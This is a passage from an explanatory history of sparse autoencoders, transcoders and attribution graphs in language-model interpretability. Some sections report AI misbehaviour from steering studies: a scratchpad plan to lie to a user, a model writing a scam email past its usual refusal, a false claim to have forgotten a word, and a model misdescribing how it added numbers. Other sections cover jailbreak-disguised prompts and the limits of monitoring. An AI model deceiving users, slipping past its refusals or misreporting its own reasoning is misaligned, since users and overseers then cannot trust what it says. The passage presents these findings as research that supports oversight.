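A control experiment raised doubts about the first of these automated ratings. The team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The median score for predicted activations was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe and predict. Human ratings and the test on output tokens both favoured the real model. High scores for describing activations are therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Sparse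 Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models.

To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captures, the team replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. This kept 79% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues consider such figures too generous because the baseline is a model with no MLP layer. In informal experiments, models trained with a much smaller MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

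### Feature splitting

The number of features that respond to a given kind of text depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to all base64 text. With 4,096 features, three responded to base64 text, and with 16,384 many more did. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token because its tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The team had not been looking for the third feature and could not explain it until they decoded its examples and found ordinary text encoded in base64.

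Splitting can go so far that one large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. The model may represent each combination with its own direction, which would let it predict the next word more sharply than by adding up what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics. But the L1 penalty could also produce such features. If "the" and "physics" are perpendicular directions that are both active with the value 1, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature along the diagonal incurs only 1.41λ. The penalty thus favors a dedicated feature for any common combination, even if the model represents only the parts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may produce too many such features, though they expect that the model also gives some combinations their own direction.

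A small dictionary may give a useful summary of a model's features, but a larger one may reveal distinctions that the small one misses. Neither study found a natural size at which to stop, which complicates the plan to list all of a model's features for safety. Cunningham and colleagues saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest one correct dictionary. Features that recur in separately trained models are some evidence that the method finds something real. Between the two one-layer transformers, the median correlation of a feature with its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

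### Could someone have done this earlier?

The arithmetic for the 4,096-feature dictionary is modest. The encoder and decoder each have 512 × 4,096 weights, or 4.2 million in total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each sample, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. With 8 billion samples, this gives

6 × 4.2 million × 8 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

At an assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes roughly half an hour. A machine ten times slower would take about six hours. The dictionary with 131,072 features, which is 32 times larger, would take less than a day at the higher speed.

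The estimate leaves out most of the practical work. The team had to train the transformer on 100 billion tokens, run it on 40 million texts, and save 10 billion vectors. At two bytes per number, the vectors fill about 10 terabytes, and the team had to shuffle them so that neighbouring tokens did not end up in the same batch. The team also published 90 dictionaries, after an unknown number of trial runs. Hardware also rarely reaches its full speed on such small matrices.

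| Study | Activations | Vectors used in training | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Residual stream of BERT, all layers together | About 40 million | About 2 days on a 1080 Ti |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Mainly residual streams of two Pythia models, one layer at a time | 5 to 50 million | Under an hour on one A40 |
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP layer of a one-layer transformer | About 8 billion | About half an hour of arithmetic (estimate) |

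Cunningham and colleagues got useful features from public models with a single graphics processor. Their runs are a better guide than the estimate, and they show that neither compute nor model access can have delayed the first results for long. The mathematics had been available since the 1990s.

The toy models gave researchers a reason to expect that a layer holds many more sparse features than it has neurons, but they came only in September 2022. Conjecture's report followed in December. Researchers soon repeated its toy experiments, even though the original code was proprietary, according to *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*. Neel Nanda also repeated the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* on a different one-layer model, in time for his comments to appear with the paper. This speed suggests that the work had more likely been waiting on an idea than on equipment.

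The second late discovery was that a method as simple as a sparse autoencoder is good enough. No efficient way to solve compressed sensing exactly is known, and the classical algorithms approximate a solution with a separate search for each vector. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and had trouble with overfitting. They also worried that a powerful search might find features that the model itself cannot extract, whereas a sparse autoencoder has roughly the same abilities as the model's own layers. The argument is sensible, but the paper doesn't back it with a detailed comparison of scores.

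Bricken and colleagues also report that more data made features "sharper" and easier to interpret, which is the best argument that scale mattered. A classical search running at the speed Yun and colleagues reached would have taken more than a year to process 8 billion vectors on the same card. But the Pythia study used less than a hundredth as many vectors, so researchers did not need large datasets to find out that the method works. Large datasets did improve the results and probably helped with the difficult MLP layers.

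Progress also depended on how much time researchers had. In *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, Conjecture's researchers wrote in April 2023 that they hadn't had much time for the project. At Anthropic, dictionary learning was at first only one of several approaches. In the paper, Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton's co-authors wrote that it was hard to convey how much tuning the two had done. Automated ratings saved some labour from 2023 onwards, though results on the shuffled model showed their limits.

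The two autumn 2023 papers are weaker evidence of independent discovery than their dates suggest. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out, and he repeated its toy experiments at Anthropic. His team credits Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders first. Sharkey estimates that the report brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

### Why the 2021 study did not start the programme

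Yun and colleagues, who included one of the founders of sparse coding, had a public transformer and enough compute, but the surge of work came only after the toy models. Their slow algorithm explains at most part of the delay, since they used about as many vectors as the later Pythia study.

They, however, offered the dictionary as a visualization tool to supplement probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to test whether a model's activations contain some known linguistic information. They observed that BERT's individual dimensions were not meaningful, but had no theory of why. Their single dictionary for all layers helped show where in the network a pattern emerges, but it was less useful for working out what one MLP layer computes. Few researchers were looking for such a tool to study circuits in language models, because the framework for attention heads came out only that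 December.

Bricken and colleagues also describe the 2021 dictionary as undercomplete, meaning that it has fewer entries than dimensions, although Yun and colleagues wrote that dictionaries like theirs typically have more. Without the superposition hypothesis, Yun and colleagues had little reason to make their dictionary much larger, or to test whether BERT computes with the dictionary's entries.

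## Sparse autoencoders on production models, 2024 onwards

After *Towards Monosemanticity*, the main worry was that sparse autoencoders would fail on a large model or cost too much to train. Seven and a half months later, on 21 May 2024, Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model it had released eleven weeks earlier. OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 in June.

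### Three dictionaries for one layer

Anthropic's team trained its autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. The team also suspected that large models spread a single feature over several layers, which it calls cross-layer superposition. The stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so it includes the parts of a feature that those layers write but not the parts that later layers add.

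The autoencoder was the same as the one used on the one-layer model, except that the penalty multiplied each activation by the length of the feature's decoder column. This meant the columns no longer had to have a length of one.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

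A feature counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The largest dictionary had 256 times as many features as the largest dictionary for the one-layer model.

Runs of this size take too much compute for trial and error, so the team measured scaling laws on smaller runs. A run's compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so each compute budget has a best split between the two. As the budget grew, the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with features rising somewhat faster. The team used these curves to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary and to narrow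 down its learning rate. But the curves only show how to reach a low loss, and the team had little confidence that loss was the best stand-in for interpretability.

### What the features respond to

One feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges and other landmarks. It was the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. To check this feature and three others, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each feature's description fit the text for about 1,000 activations per feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, but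 the researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to describe.

A feature for errors in code was tested more thoroughly. It fired on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so it detects more than typos.

The team then steered the model with the code-error feature. They split the residual stream vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, set the feature to a chosen value in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. When they set the feature high, the model invented an error message for correct code. Given faulty code and a large negative value for the feature, the model predicted what the code would have printed without the fault. The second result is hard to explain if the feature only marks odd-looking text.

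When the team set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Because that value is far outside the normal range, the result is weak evidence of how the model uses the feature in ordinary text.

Removing features that are already active gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses them. Asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model prefers "Sacramento" to "Albany". The five features whose removal most reduced that preference represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so looking only at the most active features would have missed it. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The team called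 the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps in this layer.

The evidence for typical features is weaker. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so the dictionary wasn't simply reproducing neurons. Random features also scored higher than random neurons on automated ratings, although a model with shuffled weights had received high scores on ratings of this kind.

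### Features connected with harm

The dictionaries also contained features for scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy and flattery. Setting the scam feature high could make Claude write a scam email it would normally refuse to write. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, the model's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. In another test, the team asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and the model replied that it had. When the team raised a feature for internal conflict, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

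The team warned against reading much into this. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will have features for betrayal, and a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies. The team also said the work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

The paper did compare some features with a method that needs less compute, which subtracts the average activations on a few negative examples from the average on a few positive ones. The resulting directions were impossible to interpret from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But the comparison used only a handful of examples, and later studies gave such methods far more data.

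### What the dictionaries lacked

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own feature depends mostly on how often it occurs. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. So a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

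The team thought its list of features was probably incomplete by orders of magnitude. Finding every feature in every layer with the same method would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. This is a serious problem for the plan to list every feature for safety. The reconstruction may still contain information that has no feature of its own, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone looking for a single feature that signals danger could miss that information.

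The team also had no good way to measure sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Its training data did not include conversations with an assistant, which is how people mostly use the model.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI's version had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took the activations five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK:

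f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

The rule keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The training loss is then only the reconstruction error. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ, and nothing pushes the kept values down as the L1 penalty does. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is.

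Only 7% of the features in Gao and colleagues' autoencoder were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. To keep features from dying, they initialized each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column and added a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live features fail to reconstruct. In tests without such measures, up to 90% of features died.

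Their scaling law for GPT-4 gives the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average vector. For n features, of which k are active, it is

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so a larger dictionary can't reduce it. With k = 32, doubling the number of features lowers the first term by about 11%. Extrapolated to 16.8 million features, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20, so two thirds of the error would remain however large the dictionary grew. Part of that remaining error may be unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of directions can't capture. The extrapolation is needed because OpenAI didn't have the compute to train its largest dictionary until the error stopped falling, and so left it out of the series.

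Since a low error doesn't guarantee useful features, Gao and colleagues proposed four other measures:

- **Effect on predictions.** They put the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations and measured how much worse it predicted text.
- **Known concepts.** For 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they checked how well the best single feature predicted the answer.
- **Explanations.** They described features as short token patterns and checked false alarms as well as misses. If a feature fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", the description "fires on stop" looks good until someone tests it on other uses of the word.
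- **Narrow effects.** They removed one feature at a time and measured how many output scores changed. In GPT-2 small, the effective share was 10–14%, compared with 60% for removing one dimension of the stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. Allowing more active features per token improved their match with known concepts and narrowed their effects, up to a point, but made them harder to explain.

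The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual scale, where replacing the activations with zeros scores zero. But when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that such percentages are too generous. When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations of GPT-4 features instead of the strongest ones, they also found that many features still responded to unrelated things.

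### Shuffling a hundred terabytes

An autoencoder should be trained on vectors in random order. Vectors from the same text resemble each other, so if they are grouped together, the autoencoder can learn patterns that come from the order. Shuffling was easy while the data fit on one graphics processor, and Anthropic's June 2024 post for engineers describes what happened when it no longer did.

The first solution was quick to write. The team generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among K jobs. Each job read the whole dataset and wrote out the vectors in its share. The shuffle took hours and later days, and it had become a major problem by the time the data reached 100 terabytes.

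The replacement came from a public blog post, which the team extended to several passes. In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory and writes a hundred files of one gigabyte. Applied to 100 terabytes, this works as follows:

1. A thousand jobs each read a different 100 gigabytes, shuffle them in memory and deal them out into a hundred files. All the first files together make one group of a terabyte, all the second files another, and so on.
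2. A terabyte is still too much for one job, so ten jobs repeat the procedure on each group. This splits every group into a hundred smaller groups of 10 gigabytes.
3. One job loads each small group, shuffles it and writes it out. The groups in sequence are the shuffled dataset.

The jobs read the data three times, 300 terabytes in total. With the first method, a thousand jobs would have read 100,000 terabytes. Each extra pass multiplies the amount of data the jobs can handle by a hundred: 10 terabytes with two passes, a petabyte with three, and 100 petabytes with four.

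Anthropic's figure of 100 terabytes is doubtful. It is based on 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, which Anthropic dates to the work on *Towards Monosemanticity*. That paper reports about 8 billion training vectors, from a store of 10 billion. The size of a data point fits, since 512 neurons at two bytes each make one kilobyte, but the number of data points is ten times the size of the reported store. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The team may have had larger datasets that it never described, or Anthropic may have confused the vectors with the 100 billion tokens used to train the transformer itself. The first method would have been difficult even at 10 terabytes, so the account of the bottleneck still holds.

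### Finding examples for millions of features

Researchers also need to see the texts that activate a feature, and Anthropic searched 100 million tokens to find them. With 34 million features, that makes 3.4 × 10¹⁵ token-feature pairs. Fewer than 300 features are active per token, so only about 30 billion of those pairs have an activation above zero.

The team divided the tokens and the features among many jobs. For each of its features, a job recorded the tokens in its part of the text with the highest activations, and a larger random sample of tokens that activated the feature at all. A second round of jobs merged these lists so each feature had examples from the whole dataset.

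Readers also have to see how the feature behaves on the surrounding words. This was the awkward part because the examples for one feature are scattered through the dataset, and a job handling a set of features could not easily read only the activations it needed. The team added a pass in which each job took one slice of the dataset and copied the activations each group of features would need into a separate file for that group. The last jobs could then read one file per slice, calculate the feature activations on the neighbouring tokens and write everything out for the website.

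OpenAI instead had trouble with the training itself. It split its largest autoencoder into 512 parts across processors and wrote special routines that skip calculations involving zeros. Gao and colleagues say a naive version could have been ten times slower at the largest sizes. None of these solutions required a new idea about neural networks.

### A contest with simple classifiers

On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether the features could be used to do something that was difficult by other means. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to use them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a public Google model. They compared the results with those of a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights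 from labelled examples.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with other jailbreaks. The linear probe was almost perfect on the test set, with a score of 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A classifier using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the test set.

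The team had expected the opposite, thinking that a few meaningful features would transfer well while a probe with access to everything would fit accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

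The features did help the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, because a feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two classes. The team corrected this before the final comparison, which also benefited the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that their team should give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They drew on their own study and several others, including some in which autoencoders failed at steering models or making them unlearn information. One of the other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders at spotting accidental correlations and poor data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers add that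 their early results repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong baseline. Two of these five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies' conclusions are not fully independent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also mentions positive results from earlier studies that used features to remove bias from a classifier or to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code, but each study examined a single case. Smith and colleagues report a slight advantage that Anthropic researchers found for features in detecting misuse of biology, but suspect that a better probe would remove it.

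### Features with holes in them

Some of the criticism concerns the features themselves. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one takes over. Suppose the model represents "animal" and "dog" as separate directions, and both are active whenever a dog appears. The autoencoder can capture both with a single "dog" feature that includes the animal direction. This incurs a lower L1 penalty than using two features, and under TopK it takes up one of the k places instead of two. Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that fires on every animal except dogs. Absorption is worse than feature splitting for anyone monitoring a model, because the examples that activate the general feature all look right and don't reveal the gap.

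Dictionary size also affects which features appear. Claude's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that many features are themselves combinations, so enlarging a dictionary may not produce features that can't be split further. When they applied a second autoencoder to the features of the first, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggested either looking for the basic units another way or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

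Some of these defects may be fixable. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which make a fairly small change to the loss and seem to reduce absorption substantially.

### Did the contest test the right thing?

Sam Marks, who had worked on the bias-removal study, objected that the comparison with probes did not test the main claims for sparse autoencoders, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that transfer better. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the concept people care about, while an autoencoder has no labels and may find concepts that the model uses but that people would define differently. If so, the result is better evidence about where interpretability helps than about how well the dictionaries work.

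A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons. If the method were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for it should not be so hard. Detecting harmful requests also matters in its own right.

Marks thought interpretability would be most useful where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. In the bias study, his team removed a classifier's dependence on gender without examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and he accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive. He also agreed that anyone who had counted on a complete and accurate list of features should now be much less hopeful.

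The two sides come closest to agreeing on what sparse autoencoders are useful for, and the evidence supports them. Sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting what a model or dataset contains when nobody knows what to look for. For a concept that people can already label, a linear probe usually takes less compute and works better. The hope of a complete inventory of a model's features has the least support, and Anthropic's own 2024 figures on missing features were already evidence against it.

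Sparse autoencoders remain popular in 2026, and researchers have used them to look for signs of misalignment in models. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the lack of known true features as a critical problem, because without them it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has recovered anything meaningful.

### Waiting for engineers

The large-model results did not have to wait for a new idea, because the method was public by October 2023. GPT-4 had been available to customers since March of that year. Only employees had access to the models' activations, which limited who could do the work but did not delay Anthropic or OpenAI.

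Compute limited both labs. OpenAI could not finish training its largest dictionary, and Anthropic had to fit its own to a fixed compute budget. But the features for code errors, the Lakers and California all came from Anthropic's smallest dictionary, which had 1/32 as many features as its largest. A much smaller budget would have been enough to show that the method works on a commercial model.

The remaining factor was engineering. The list of contributions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* supports the claim in Anthropic's recruiting post about the need for engineers. Team members split the autoencoder across several processors, enlarged the system for collecting activations, built the new shuffle and wrote software to manage long chains of dependent jobs. The whole interpretability team had 18 people.

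Anthropic also says it did not know at first whether sparse autoencoders would work, and that it avoids investing heavily in infrastructure until an idea has succeeded. So the lack of infrastructure in late 2023 was partly a choice. The team could have started building earlier, but in 2022 it was also considering models without superposition, which would have made a pipeline for training dictionaries unnecessary. The one-layer result justified the investment, and engineers' time then limited progress for most of the next seven and a half months. Much of the work could be done in parallel, so a larger engineering team in October 2023 would probably have produced the next result sooner, though a year earlier such a team might well have built the wrong infrastructure.

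## Transcoders and attribution graphs, 2024 to 2025

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained features for Kobe Bryant and for California, but they did not show how the model gets from one to the other. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at one point in a network into features. It does not explain how the attention and MLP layers turn those activations into the activations at the next point.

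Researchers can put one autoencoder before an MLP layer and another after it, then estimate how much each earlier feature affects each later one. Sam Marks and co-authors linked features this way in 2024, in the study that removed a classifier's dependence on gender, and called the results sparse feature circuits. They estimated the effects from gradients, much as attribution patching does. But a link across an MLP layer still runs through the layer's neurons, so its strength depends on what else is active.

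Even for a single neuron, one number may not describe how a feature affects the output. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two features. When both equal 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so each seems to account for all of it, and the two effects add up to 2. But when a is 1 and b is 0, the output is already 0, so removing a changes nothing.

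### Predicting a layer's output

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing the input. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. each used transcoders to graph how features affect one another on a given prompt.

In a transcoder, the nonlinear step is part of the feature, and all the inputs to the feature are added together before that step. A feature that replaced the neuron in the example would have a score of a + b − 1 before its ReLU. The contributions to this score are 1 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the constant, and none depends on the others.

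*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for choosing transcoders over autoencoders. It also traces the approach back to the 2021 framework for attention heads, which already held the attention proportions fixed and discussed extending the method to MLP layers. In 2021, though, nobody had interpretable units to replace the neurons.

### One feature for several layers

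Attribution graphs built with one transcoder per layer tend to contain long, repetitive chains of features. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially in length from layer to layer, and each layer divides its input by a measure of that length before using it. Older information therefore fades unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path in which every step was a Copenhagen feature.

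Anthropic's crosscoders, from October 2024, addressed the repetition by letting a single feature read from and write to several layers. This design suits the cross-layer superposition that the team had suspected in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, it makes circuits harder to trace, because a feature that reads early and late layers together has no definite place in the order of computation. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of March 2025 restores the order by having each feature read the residual stream at one layer, then contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

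Let xˡ be the residual stream at layer l and yˡ the output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)  and  ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

JumpReLU keeps a score if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The sum runs over all layers up to l, so ŷˡ combines what features from every earlier layer write there. Training minimises

L = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Wᵢˡ‖ aᵢˡ)

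where Wᵢˡ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off just below 1. It is 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3, so once a feature is clearly active, more activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, unlike with the L1 penalty.

Anthropic trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, and on an 18-layer research model.

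| Model | Features in the largest CLT | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | About 3 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | About 16 billion |

The Haiku dictionary is therefore the less accurate of the two, even though it has three times as many features and more of them are active per token.

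### From a rough substitute to an exact one

The simplest use of a CLT is to run the language model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. The attention layers work as usual, but small errors in early layers compound because they change the inputs to later features.

For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones, so the 50% doesn't apply to ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to guess. It is remarkable that half of these harder predictions stay the same when sparse features replace every MLP layer, but a replacement that differs from the original on half of these tokens is a poor guide to any particular answer.

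To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record everything.
2. They swap the MLP layers for CLT features.
3. They fix the attention proportions, and the lengths that the normalisation steps divide by, at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, as a constant.

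Step 4 forces every activation and output to match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which has the right value at one point but may be wrong elsewhere. The benefit is that the links between features are linear for this prompt.

### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors from step 4, and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

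edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt:

w(s → t) = Σₗ (dₛˡ)ᵀ Jₗ eₜ

Here dₛˡ is the vector that s writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction that t reads. The matrix Jₗ adds up all the routes from where s writes at layer l to where t reads, through the residual stream and through attention heads with their proportions fixed. The sum over l runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. If s and t are at the same position and no head lies between them, Jₗ only applies the fixed rescaling, and w is a plain virtual weight of the kind Elhage and colleagues used.

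A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 therefore adds 1.5 to the score of t. Apart from constant terms, t's incoming edges add up exactly to its score before the JumpReLU. One backward pass through the model computes all the edges into t, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, the researchers replace every weight with its absolute value and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N. Its square gives the strength of all two-step paths, its cube that of all three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence of each node on each other node is

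B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

If the output receives 60% of its input from one feature, and that feature receives half of its own input from a second, the second feature has an influence of 0.3 along this path. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two strong paths that cancel each other out both count as important.

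Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues show this trade-off on a prompt about the acronym of an "International Advanced Security Group". Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors or pruned nodes.

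| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

For many other prompts, hundreds of nodes remain. Researchers then read the features one by one, looking at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and group features that play the same role. The team tried to automate this step with clustering, but no method worked for all cases. Two researchers could group the same graph differently, and the simple diagrams in the papers depend on these choices.

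### How the 18-layer model writes "DAG"

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

Three features respond to "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers grouped them. The graph then has three main paths. "Digital" promotes features for a D in the first open place of the acronym, "Analytics" promotes a feature for an A in the second, and "Group" promotes features for a G in the third. These lead into features for "DA" and then "DAG", which raise the score of the token "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there.

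"National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of a feature group's activations in the original model and observed the downstream effects. Reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for that word's initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA". Reversing the feature for an A in the second place had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required five times the strength. The researchers note that this group contains only one feature, compared with six for the D, and affects the answer only indirectly.

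### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 to get 95 using several parallel paths. One path works on the last digits. It includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum, for example with features for sums near 92. The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the model needs the intermediate "6 plus 9" features for a mathematical reason. Before its nonlinear step, a feature's score is a constant plus one amount for each of the two numbers, which gives

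score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on both pairs on the left. It would then also fire on at least one of the pairs on the right, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature therefore can't detect a sum in one step, and an earlier step has to detect particular combinations of inputs. The same argument applies to the neurons of the original model, so the lookup features are probably not just an artifact of the CLT.

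When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place, while the tens digit stayed right. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. There is good evidence that the model uses separate routes for size and last digit, but the details are less certain.

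When someone asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but nothing in the graph resembles this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a different process.

### Dallas, rabbits and Michael Batkin

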